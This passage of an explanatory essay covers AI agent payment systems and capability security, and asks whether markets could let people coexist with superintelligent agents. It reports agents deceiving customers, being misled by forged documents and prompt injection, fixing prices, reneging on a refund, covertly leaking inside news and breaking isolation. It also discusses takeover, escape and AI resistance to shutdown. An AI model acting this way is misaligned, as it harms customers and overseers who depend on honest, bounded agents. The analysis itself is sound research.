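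The money stays with Fred's bank or card issuer until the last step. The agent holds signed permissions and a private key, so a thief who copies the permissions can't use them without the key. If the shingles never arrive, Fred can ask his card issuer to reverse the charge. AP2 supplies mandates and receipts as evidence but leaves the dispute to the card network. PayPal says that under AP2 the user, merchant or issuer is accountable, not the agent.

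Fred's terms protect him only if he writes them well. If he doesn't name acceptable merchants, the agent could buy poor shingles from Mallory for $599. He also wants only one load. AP2 forbids presenting an open mandate again unless the previous attempt was rejected, but it makes the shopping agent responsible for following this rule, even though it elsewhere treats that agent as a potential attacker. A company that recorded every mandate it had honored could catch a second use, much as the mint catches double spending.

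### Paying a cent for a web page

The name x402 comes from "402 Payment Required", a web status code that went unused for decades. Suppose the agent wants the hail records for Fred's street and a weather service charges one cent. The server replies with its price and address. The agent signs an authorization that fixes the amount, payee and expiry time and includes a single-use number. As the *Exact Scheme* specification requires, a company called a facilitator checks the signature, the buyer's balance, the time limit and whether anyone has used the number before. It then submits the authorization to a blockchain and pays the network fee.

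The money is usually USDC, a stablecoin that Circle issues and redeems for dollars. Circle's contract moves the cent from the agent's address to the seller's. The facilitator can't redirect the cent, because any change to the payment would invalidate the signature. Coinbase, which started x402, can hold the agent's private key and limit the size of each payment, the total over a period, and the payees. If a payment's outcome is unclear, the software still counts the money as spent.

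Once the payment settles, nobody can reverse it. Coinbase tells sellers that they can refund a buyer by sending a new transfer, and tells buyers to choose carefully whom they pay. MPP's *Refunds*, documentation for a rival system from Stripe and Tempo, likewise leaves refunds to the seller. Fred's agent therefore pays first, with no escrow, which is a reasonable risk for one cent but not for $600.

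In May 2026 the x402 project accepted *Add authCapture scheme specification* (A1igator, 2026), a design for larger sums that can hold a buyer's money until the seller collects it or someone cancels. It builds on an existing escrow contract on Base, Coinbase's blockchain. In *The x402 protocol moved $2.6 billion last month* (2026), Bitquery counted 168,506 authorizations, 109 cancellations and 70 refunds through that contract in August, and concluded that buyers were keeping what they bought. But the processor behind nearly all of these payments collected about $32 per payment on average, so many of the buyers may have been people. The escrow also holds only the money, whereas the exchange between Alice and Bob put both sides' assets in escrow.

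### Which of these rights can an agent trade?

To count as a tradable eright, what the agent holds should be exclusively transferable, verifiable by a third party, and usable in further contracts.

| What the agent holds | Exclusive transfer? | Can a third party check it? | Usable in another contract? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Open AP2 mandate | No, it requires this agent's key | Yes, by its signatures | No, only in a purchase that fits its terms |
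| Signed x402 payment | No, it names one payee | Yes, by its signature and the ledger | Only where a contract is built to accept it |
| USDC balance | Yes | Yes, on the public ledger | Yes, in any contract on that blockchain |
| Hail records | No, the seller keeps a copy | Seldom | Rarely |

Only the money passes all three tests. AP2's current version doesn't cover delegation from one shopping agent to another, so Fred's agent can't sell its place in a sale the way Alice sold her seat in the option contract. Most x402 sellers offer data or computing services, which they deliver in response to a request. A seller could issue tokens for 1,000 future requests, and an agent could resell the ones it didn't need. Coinbase instead suggests prepaid credits in the seller's own billing system, where they are worth only what that seller allows.

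Payment systems for AI agents rely on identity and institutions for much of the control that references provide in Miller's designs. In AP2, a list of trusted agent providers can replace the user's signature, and the card issuer can require further proof from the user. For x402 payments, Coinbase screens both parties against sanctions lists. Circle can freeze the USDC at any address, which prevents further transfers but doesn't return the money.

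### Agents with their own keys

An ordinary Ethereum account has one private key, and whoever holds it can do anything with the account. Giving that key to an agent is like giving it Fred's main purse. The survey by Xia, Li and colleagues (2026), in *Toward Web 4.0*, describes newer accounts that are themselves contracts and can apply rules before they act. Such an account can accept a temporary key for an agent, with an expiry date and a spending limit. The survey models the rules as a function

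P(agent, transaction, state) → allow or deny.

This is closer to an access control list than to an object capability because the agent's identity is one of the inputs, although the limits can be as tight as those of `payCarol`. Creating a simple account of this kind uses 381,489 units of gas, about 18 times as much as an ordinary transfer. A newer standard lets existing accounts adopt a contract's code, but combining the two approaches allows attacks that neither allows alone. Only two of the 13 Ethereum standards written specifically for AI agents are final.

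Developers are still adding basic protections. In *The Web4 Agent Economy*, Jin, Wu and colleagues (2026) classified 377 problems reported in 75 software projects and found that missing security controls were the most common kind. Just over half of the reports received a substantive response. Typical repairs moved the signing key away from the rest of the agent, added a confirmation step, or withheld the service until the payment had settled.

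An agent can also register an identity on a blockchain and collect ratings there. Jin and colleagues counted 386,665 identities and 527,270 ratings in August 2026. The BNB Smart Chain had 62% of the identities but 2% of the ratings. ASPERN's *Agent-rail traffic, day by day* reports that ten addresses wrote 38% of the ratings it read, and that 89% of rated agents had only one rater. The tracker is little known, and its figures deserve some caution. A buyer would learn little from a single rater's ratings, since that rater could be the agent's owner.

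### When a purchase brings new authority

An agent can buy authority as well as data. Suppose Fred lets his agent spend $20 on a cloud server that may read one set of files. The agent pays the right company the right amount and gets the server. But the company's default settings give the server an administrator's credential, so the agent now has far more authority than Fred intended.

Zhu and Wang's September 2026 proposal, *Runtime Authorization for Resources Acquired by AI Agents*, shows that no check of the payment alone can prevent this. If two purchases leave identical records but deliver different powers, a program that checks only the records must treat the purchases alike. Spending limits also miss anything free. An agent allowed one helper could enroll four free ones by using four names. Even if Fred gets his $20 back, the agent may still have the credential.

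Their design puts a broker between the seller and the agent. The broker holds each delivery in quarantine while another program queries the provider about what the item can actually do. The broker activates the item only if everything the agent would then hold stays within Fred's limits. These limits can cover combinations, such as letting an agent read sensitive files or publish to the web but not both, which addresses permissions that are harmful only together. The agent never sees the credential. It receives a handle that it can't pass on, and the broker checks every use. This is much like giving Bob `reader` instead of the file, except that the broker consults a central policy.

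In tests, the rules accepted all 20 harmless sequences of events and rejected all 40 unsafe ones. In a smaller trial with real software containers, both legitimate requests succeeded and none of the 16 unsafe ones started an unauthorized container. Zhu and Wang chose these cases themselves, and their proofs assume that the broker sees every acquisition and never underestimates what an item can do. The second assumption seems harder to meet, because providers often change their products. The proposal covers only kinds of purchase that someone has described in advance.

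### How much trade is there?

In July, the Linux Foundation (2026) launched a body to govern the x402 protocol, with 40 members that include Visa, Mastercard and Google. The organizations behind x402 mostly report numbers of payments. Coinbase says its facilitator has processed more than 100 million. A counter on x402's website showed 75 million payments worth $24.24 million over 30 days in April, according to Genfinity (2026), and OpenZeppelin (2026) repeated those figures in July. *AI agents are on a shopping spree* (Grigera Naón, 2026) reports that the analysis company Chainalysis had counted over 138 million agent payments on Base by October.

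Independent measurements show much less money. Visa's *Agentic payments from the ground up* puts x402's adjusted volume since May 2025 at about $15.0 million over 109.6 million transactions, or 14 cents each. Jin and colleagues found 11.64 million payments on Base in 30 days last summer, worth $639,049. The April counter showed about 38 times as much money over the same length of time. It may have covered more blockchains, and trade may have fallen, but neither seems likely to explain the whole gap.

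Many of these payments aren't trade. Because the facilitator covers the network fee, anyone can pay themselves millions of times for almost nothing. Ling, Zhou and colleagues (2026), in *How Agentic Is Agentic Commerce?*, traced 136.7 million payments on Base over 280 days, worth $44.1 million. They classed 21% as fictitious because the money went back to the same wallet or around a closed loop. Another 64% stayed within groups of linked wallets. Genuine trade was worth between $187,861 and $20.3 million, where the lower figure is the amount that demonstrably reached a service they could name. They estimate that generating the same number of payments would cost about $356,000 in fees.

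Telling which buyers were AI agents is harder still, since an ordinary script leaves the same record. *Who's Actually Paying?* (Hodge, 2026) filters out self-payments and other suspicious flows, then attributes between 0.6% and 7.5% of the remaining $25.6 million to agents, or roughly $154,000 to $1.9 million since May 2025. The lower estimate could miss an agent that buys the same service every day.

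A small market does seem to exist. In its August data, Bitquery found one wallet that had sent 13.2 million payments to a single address in 52 days, and a loop of one-cent payments on another blockchain. Without these two, about 2.2 million payments a month remained, spread over thousands of buyers and sellers. The typical seller on Base earned $2.50 that month. Few casual sellers lasted, but about three-quarters of sellers with at least ten payments in July were still trading in August. This market comes closer to the population that Miller and Drexler imagined than AMIX or Electric Communities ever did, though the sums are tiny. AP2's purchases leave no comparable public record.

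### What happened when agents bargained

Capability rules would have prevented some failures in early trials. In the spring of 2025, Anthropic and the testing company Andon Labs had a Claude model run a small shop in Anthropic's San Francisco office for about a month. For a time, it told customers to pay into an account it had made up. It could not have done this if its software had only let it hand out a reference to the shop's real purse. Later that year, a successor ran a vending machine in the Wall Street Journal's newsroom, supervised by an AI "chief executive". Reporters used forged board minutes to convince the successor that the board had suspended the supervisor's powers, and it gave away its stock. In a capability system, the reporters would have needed a reference to the supervisor's off switch to suspend it, and a document could not have given them one.

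The San Francisco shop also declined $100 for a six-pack of soft drinks that cost about $15, and it sold metal cubes for less than it had paid for them. Its net worth fell from about $1,000 to under $800. An escrow agent would have approved all these sales, since both sides delivered what they had agreed to. A wrapper could forbid sales below cost but couldn't make the shop accept a good offer.

Secure exchange also has no effect on who gets the better bargain. In Anthropic's Project Deal, 69 employees each received $100, and Claude agents bought and sold their belongings for them. The agents made 186 deals worth just over $4,000. In parallel runs, Anthropic gave some people a stronger model and others a weaker one. The stronger model sold for more and bought for less, but people with the weaker one did not seem to notice they were doing worse. Theft was unlikely because the participants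 all worked for the same company, so the trial tested bargaining and not the security of exchange.

Manipulation affects the decision to buy, before any money moves. Microsoft's Magentic Marketplace, a 2025 simulation, had 100 customer agents order meals and home repairs from 300 business agents. Customers favored the first offer they received so strongly that replying quickly gave a business a 10- to 30-fold advantage over offering better quality. Some businesses also used fake awards, invented reviews or prompt injection. Claude Sonnet 4 resisted all of these, but prompt injection led GPT-4o and some smaller models to send all their payments to the manipulator. Limiting payments to a list of approved payees would help if the manipulator wasn't on it, but these customers were looking for businesses they didn't yet know. The models are now old, and newer ones may choose better.

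Collusion can harm people who aren't party to the contracts. In early 2026, Andon Labs had several models run competing simulated vending machines. Claude Opus 4.6, under instructions to maximize its balance, persuaded its three rivals to fix prices. It also promised a customer a refund and then decided not to send it. A contract written in code could have forced it to pay the refund, but contracts of that kind would also have made the price-fixing agreement easier to enforce. Agents may also be able to collude without talking. In a 2024 study by the economists Sara Fish, Yannai Gonczarowski and Ran Shorrer, pricing agents based on GPT-4 settled on prices above the competitive level without being told to collude.

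### Should somebody design the market?

*Virtual Agent Economies* (2025), by Nenad Tomašev and colleagues at Google DeepMind, argues that good rules for each trade are not enough. It classifies agent economies by whether someone designed them or they emerged on their own, and by how easily money and financial problems can pass between them and the human economy. Tomašev and colleagues expect the current path to lead to an economy that nobody designed, with so few barriers that a crash among agents could spread to the human economy. They want designers to build "sandbox" economies that let people control those connections.

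They also propose auctions in which every user's agent starts with the same amount of a virtual currency. The idea comes from the philosopher Ronald Dworkin, who imagined shipwrecked people dividing an island by bidding with equal numbers of clamshells. Other markets would reward agents for working toward goals a society has chosen. Credentials would show who is responsible for each agent, and human and automated overseers would watch for abuse.

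This addresses questions that the capability designers largely left open, such as who should hold what at the start and who should watch for cartels. The trials also show how hard it would be to do. Everyone in Project Deal started with $100, and the people with the stronger model still came out ahead, so equal budgets don't produce equal results unless the agents are about equally good. Controlling the connections to the human economy also has a drawback, because an agent that needs a roof repaired has to pay Carol in money she can spend, and x402 developed around a stablecoin that people can exchange for dollars.

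## Could it let people coexist with superintelligent agents?

In Project Deal, people with the weaker model got worse bargains and did not seem to notice. Miller is interested in a much wider gap, between people and a superintelligence, an AI that outperforms them at nearly every intellectual task. He thinks people could live alongside such agents without trusting them, provided that an agent could get what it wanted only by offering others something they wanted. *Gaming the future* (Duettmann, Miller and Peterson, 2022), a book from the Foresight Institute, a nonprofit that Drexler co-founded, makes this case. *Cyber, Nano, and AGI Risks* (Peterson, Miller and Duettmann, 2017) had already set out much of the argument.

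The better-known approach, associated with the philosopher Nick Bostrom and the AI researcher Eliezer Yudkowsky, is to give the first superintelligence the right goals. Peterson and colleagues object that safety would then depend on first answering questions that philosophers have disputed for thousands of years. They compare the approach to searching for a perfect dictator. In a talk for the Foresight Institute, Miller contrasts it with James Madison's approach to designing the US Constitution. Madison wanted institutions that would check each other, because he didn't count on finding good rulers.

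### The argument in six premises

The proposal depends on all of these:

1. Civilization is already more intelligent than any of its members, and it serves human interests because its members mostly deal with each other voluntarily. For this to be true, voluntary deals must benefit the people who make them without doing much harm to others.
2. AI agents can join civilization as new members, as companies and governments did before them. There must be many of them, with different goals, and none can have a decisive lead.
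3. If an agent can get what it wants only through voluntary deals, nobody has to check its goals. Someone has to close every other route, including theft, force and deception.
4. Secure software can close the routes that run through computers, however intelligent the attacker is. The software must be correct, and so must the hardware under it.
5. Stronger agents will keep the rules because they gain more by keeping them than by overthrowing them. They must expect an attempt to fail, or at least to cost too much.
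6. People will still have something to offer. They need either useful skills or property that agents want.

The first premise draws on a 1988 thought experiment by Miller and Drexler, in which something is placed in a box, given problems and rewards through a window, and judged by what it can solve. A box of algae and fish can turn light into chemical energy. A person can solve many more kinds of problem, and an industrial civilization more still. Peterson and colleagues add that large institutions are already superintelligences in this sense and that civilization has largely survived them. That is some evidence for the second premise, but companies and governments have always needed people to run them.

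The third premise is the boldest. *Welcome New Players*, a chapter of the Foresight Institute's book, says that if there are many agents and all their dealings are voluntary, "we need not worry about their goal structure." On this view, an agent that wants more resources would be no more alarming than a company that wants more customers.

Nobody involved thinks today's computers meet the fourth premise. According to a summary of another of Miller's Foresight Institute talks, civilization's infrastructure is extremely insecure, and attacks are still limited by human effort, but AI is already changing this. In 2017 Peterson and colleagues expected attackers to build software that could find unknown flaws while in contact with its target, and they doubted that existing systems would survive it. Their most urgent recommendation by far was to rebuild the US electric grid's software on capabilities.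 They were pessimistic about the prospects, because a security mechanism that costs even 3% more has little chance of wide adoption, and a small company can usually rely on attackers preferring bigger targets.

### When the boundary breaks

Their forecast about attack software has held up well. The UK's AI Security Institute reported in *Cyber Testing of GPT-6.2 Astra and GPT-6 Astra* (2026) that these models, with their safeguards off, had broken into a simulated company network that had no deliberately planted way in. In August 2026 the independent evaluator METR found that AI agents meant to be isolated from each other had communicated and joined in an attack on a real company.

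The first result supports the warning about ordinary networks more than it undermines the proposed remedy. The second is harder to reconcile with the remedy, which promises isolation. Miller's induction applies only to groups of objects that start with no references between them. Agents that can all write to a shared service don't meet that condition, even if their operators believed they were separate. People can therefore rely on the proof only if they know exactly what is connected to what.

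The designers' reply is to build the boundary from software that a computer has proved correct. Their main example is seL4, a microkernel, which is the small core of an operating system. Programs on seL4 can use memory and devices only through capabilities. The developers wrote a precise description of what the kernel should do, and a proof checker confirmed that the code does it. If a program has no capability for a block of memory, the kernel refuses its request, however intelligent the program is. Peterson and colleagues therefore claim that formal security "is independent of the intelligence of the attacker", and that people could achieve it before anyone builds a superintelligence.

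The method has worked on real machines. DARPA (2025), the US military's research agency, describes testing software developed with formal methods on a small quadcopter and then on a much larger helicopter, Boeing's Unmanned Little Bird, while a red team of friendly hackers attacked it. In one test, the attackers took over some of an aircraft's subsystems but could not affect its safe operation. This illustrates least authority, since losing one part of the system didn't mean losing the flight controls. The exercises also found weaknesses to fix, so testing was still necessary despite the proofs.

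The main objection to the proposal used to be how much work the proofs took. The original seL4 proof, finished in 2009, covered about 8,700 lines of C and took roughly 20 person-years. AI models can now produce long machine-checked proofs far faster than people can. Nobody has to trust the model that wrote a proof, because a much smaller program checks every step.

Someone still has to decide what to prove. Researchers found that one of the rules for the nineteen-line mint was ambiguous and that the rules relied on an unstated assumption, even though they look obvious. A model that wrote both the rules and the proof could leave out the rule that mattered, and the checker would still accept the proof.

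### Attacks outside the model

A proof about a kernel has roughly this form:

the hardware behaves as described → the software behaves as specified.

Intelligence doesn't help an agent make a valid implication fail, but it helps greatly in finding a case where the premises are false or the conclusion falls short of what people needed.

In 2014, researchers showed that a program could change bits in a computer's memory without writing to them, by reading neighboring rows of the memory chip very rapidly. No rule about references covers this, because the object-capability model depends on memory keeping what a program stores there. If such a change hit a table of capabilities, it could create a reference that nobody had granted. A manufacturer could also deliberately build a trap door into a chip. Peterson and colleagues suggest randomizing each chip's layout so that no single alteration would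 work on most chips. They estimate that such chips would perform at least ten times worse than ordinary ones. Running a program on Ethereum avoids reliance on any single chip, but costs at least a further ten thousand times more.

They do see blockchains as a training ground, where thieves quickly eliminate weak software and only "bulletproof" systems survive. The record since 2017 is less encouraging. GMX's lock had been in place for four years before an attacker bypassed it, and Hardened JavaScript had a flaw even though specialists in this kind of security wrote it.

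An agent could also get around a proof by persuading people. Bostrom has warned that a superintelligence with only a text link to the outside might persuade its handlers to release it. Peterson and colleagues find that degree of gullibility implausible and suggest experiments to measure it. But an agent needs to persuade only one person who holds the right capability. Ordinary criminals persuaded the Arup employee, who saw fake video of colleagues, and the Bybit staff who approved transfers. Requiring a quorum of key holders would make this harder, though a good enough argument might persuade all of them.

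Agents can also use a permitted channel for a purpose nobody intended. Welcome New Players describes a study by De Witt and colleagues in which an AI had bad inside news about Microsoft. It was not supposed to disclose the news, but it was allowed to discuss the weather. When asked about the shares, it mentioned clouds on the horizon, a kind of remark the boundary was meant to let through. Human readers missed the hint, but another AI worked out the news and changed its advice.

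A robot can cut a computer's power cable without holding any reference to the computer. Peterson and colleagues want networks of physical devices that watch and restrain each other, including the watchers. Such a system faces all the difficulties of enforcing a digital right in the physical world, and the first group able to deploy one might attack before its rivals caught up. They "see no simple answer" to this last problem.

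### Would perfect security be enough?

Suppose every boundary holds. Nobody can take Carol's savings, and every contract pays out as written. Then a machine learns to repair roofs.

In *Gradual Disempowerment*, Kulveit, Douglas and colleagues (2025) agree with Miller that economies, governments and cultures now serve people fairly well, but they give a different reason. Companies need workers and customers, and governments need taxpayers, so these systems have had to keep people reasonably well off. In the United States, about 60% of GDP goes to labor, and consumer spending makes up about 70% of GDP. If AI does the work, most of the money stops flowing to workers, who then have less say in what the economy produces. On this account, voluntary exchange served people because they had something to sell, so it could stop serving them even if no agent steals anything or conspires with another.

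The standard reassurance is comparative advantage, which Welcome New Players relies on. Even if AI is better than Carol at everything, both can gain if each does what it gives up least to do. Suppose an AI's hour is worth V in its best use, and it can do one hour of Carol's work in 1/k of an hour. Her customers won't pay her more than the AI would charge, so

Carol's hourly wage ≤ V ÷ k.

If V is $1,000 and the AI is ten times as fast, Carol can charge up to $100 an hour for repairing roofs, because an hour of her work would take the AI six minutes, in which it could earn $100 elsewhere. But if anyone can run another copy for $1 an hour, competition will push V toward $1 and Carol's wage toward ten cents. In theory, trade still benefits them both, but she can't live on that wage. Kulveit and colleagues emphasize that AI systems can multiply easily, whereas a human expert needs years of training.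 A high V is also dangerous, because agents that earn so much can outbid Carol for land and energy.

In 2017 Peterson and colleagues discussed this more frankly than the later chapter does. They wrote that their argument depends on people having skills or capital to offer, that human skills would probably lose nearly all their value, and that many people have no capital. Their remedy is Drexler's "Inheritance Day", when everyone alive would receive an equal, tradable share of the unclaimed resources of space. A trust would release most of each share gradually, so that nobody could sell it all cheaply in the first week.

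People who own capital in a fast-growing economy could become very rich and still have little influence. Suppose Carol owns $1,000 of an economy that doubles in size every month. Her holding doubles too, but each month she spends a tenth of what it was worth at the start of that month, so it grows by a factor of 1.9. After a year she has about $2.2 million, but the economy is 4,096 times its original size, and her share of it has fallen by about 46%. Kulveit and colleagues call this relative disempowerment. It becomes absolute if the price of necessities rises faster than her wealth.

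Drexler's plan also needs someone to stop agents that reach the resources first from taking them. Peterson and colleagues cite Coase to argue that trade will put the resources to good use whoever owns them initially. This argument is about efficiency and doesn't establish how much Carol will end up with.

Her property could also lose its protection lawfully, without any hacking. A state funded by taxes on AI profits has little reason to represent its citizens, and Kulveit and colleagues expect companies to use their growing wealth to influence both policy and public opinion. If the law changes, the issuer of Carol's purse will follow the new law.

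None of this has to happen. *Why do we need social singularity?* (2026), a critique of such scenarios, points out that they all assume AI progress continues uninterrupted while people gradually lose power. Workers who lose their jobs still have votes for some time and may use them to interrupt that progress. Kulveit and colleagues answer a similar objection by arguing that resistance in one area is hard to sustain under pressure from the others. Their argument shows that secure property and voluntary exchange can't rule out this loss of power, but it doesn't establish how likely the loss is.

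### Property rights for the agents

*AI Rights for Human Safety* (Salib and Goldstein, 2026) gives the proposal its best support from outside the capability tradition. Under current law, the company that made an AI system owns it. If the system's goals only partly match the company's, the company will want to switch it off or retrain it, and the system has reason to resist. Each side may then do best by attacking first, although both would be better off at peace.

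Salib and Goldstein propose giving AIs the rights to own property, make contracts and sue. These rights would work through ordinary trade. People might pay an AI in computing power for the cure to a cancer, for example, and billions of such deals would make peace worth more to both sides than victory. Some obvious alternatives fail. Threatening to punish an AI adds little if it already expects to be shut down. A promise never to shut it down isn't credible, since people could break the promise later. A single peace treaty between the two sides wouldn't work either, because after a breach there would be nobody left to sue.

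A small game shows how this works. The numbers are only illustrative, with the people's payoff first and the AI's second:

| | AI keeps the peace | AI attacks |
|---|---|---|
| People keep the peace | 3, 3 | 0, 4 |
| People attack | 4, 0 | 1, 1 |

Without trade, each side does better by attacking, whatever the other does. If trade adds 5 to each side's payoff when both keep the peace, each gets 8 by keeping the peace with a peaceful opponent and only 4 by attacking. But the best response to an attack is still to attack, which yields 1 instead of 0. Trade therefore makes peace stable once both sides expect it, but it doesn't create that expectation.

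Mints and escrow could enforce many deals that are too small for a court. But they can't replace the legal rights, because a purse is safe only from programs that lack a reference to it. The company that runs the agent's computer can read the agent's memory or turn the machine off.

The benefit also depends on what people have to sell. If trade with people adds only 0.5 to the AI's payoff, the AI gets 3.5 from peace and 4 from attacking. Salib and Goldstein expect people to keep a comparative advantage for longer than many commentators think, partly because AI labor may become very valuable. This is the high-V case above, which fails if copies are cheap. Rights for AI systems could make war less likely, but they may also speed up the loss of human influence that Kulveit and colleagues fear, since an agent that can own property can accumulate it. Salib and Goldstein acknowledge that these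 rights are not a panacea.

### Why would the strong keep the rules?

*Iterate the Game*, the last chapter of the Foresight Institute's book, argues that people should make the arrangement good enough that using it has a higher expected value than trying to overthrow it. The rules would then be a Schelling point, an option that everyone settles on because they expect everyone else to.

The condition is easy to write down. Say an agent owns a fraction s of the economy. An attack succeeds with probability p and destroys a fraction d of everything. If it succeeds, the agent gets all that remains, and if it fails, the agent loses what it had. An agent that cares only about its expected wealth will keep the rules as long as

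s ≥ p × (1 − d).

If an attack would destroy half of everything, an agent that owns 40% of the economy needs more than an 80% chance of success for the attack to be worthwhile. An agent that owns 1% needs just over 2%. Agents with a lot of property therefore have more reason to be careful than those with little, which can be tempted to gamble. Small agents hold back because their chance of success is close to zero, and secure software helps keep it there.

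The forecast in Iterate the Game makes this more worrying. Following the economist Robin Hanson, the paper predicts that competition will push most future activity toward subsistence, with pockets of surplus for those who choose not to expand. It argues that subsistence needn't involve suffering, since an artificial mind might find its work fulfilling. But agents at subsistence have hardly anything to lose, and people living in one of the pockets of surplus would be worth robbing.

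### Is the balance an assumption or a result?

For p to stay small, the other agents have to be willing and able to stop an attacker. Welcome New Players concedes that agents can stop expecting one another to deal voluntarily if one entity grows nearly as large as the rest of the world combined. The updated edition of *Gaming the Future* (Duettmann, 2024) says "a winner-takes-all arms race to expand first" is possible.

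Some forces might produce a balance without anyone planning it. Specialists have local knowledge that a central system lacks, and agents that are each small compared with the rest share an interest in stopping any one of them from taking over. Welcome New Players considers it possible that AI systems will remain separate and specialized. But specialization doesn't stop one company or model from supplying most of the services. Ten thousand copies of a model may have the same goals and make the same mistakes, so they shouldn't be counted as ten thousand independent checks.

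Strong agents may also find it easier to ally against weak ones. As Welcome New Players points out, AI agents might read each other's source code, prove how they will behave, and make commitments that people can't match. A contract host would enforce an alliance against people just as it would enforce a sale of shares. The chapter blames atrocities against animals on the lack of voluntary arrangements between species. But people had elaborate property and contract law among themselves for centuries and seldom extended it to animals, which had no way to insist on it.

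In 2017 Peterson and colleagues agreed with Bostrom that a sudden takeover by one AI was more likely than a gradual arrival of many. They argued that anyone able to give the first superintelligence the right goals could instead arrange for many parties to deploy such systems at once, serving different ends. This doesn't follow, because whoever can control one system may be unable to control what thousands of other owners do with theirs. The plan also requires whoever is ahead in the race to give up the lead. Peterson and colleagues therefore mostly assume a balance of power among the systems. Capabilities could help agents of similar strength deal with each other safely, but the rules about references don't keep their strength similar.
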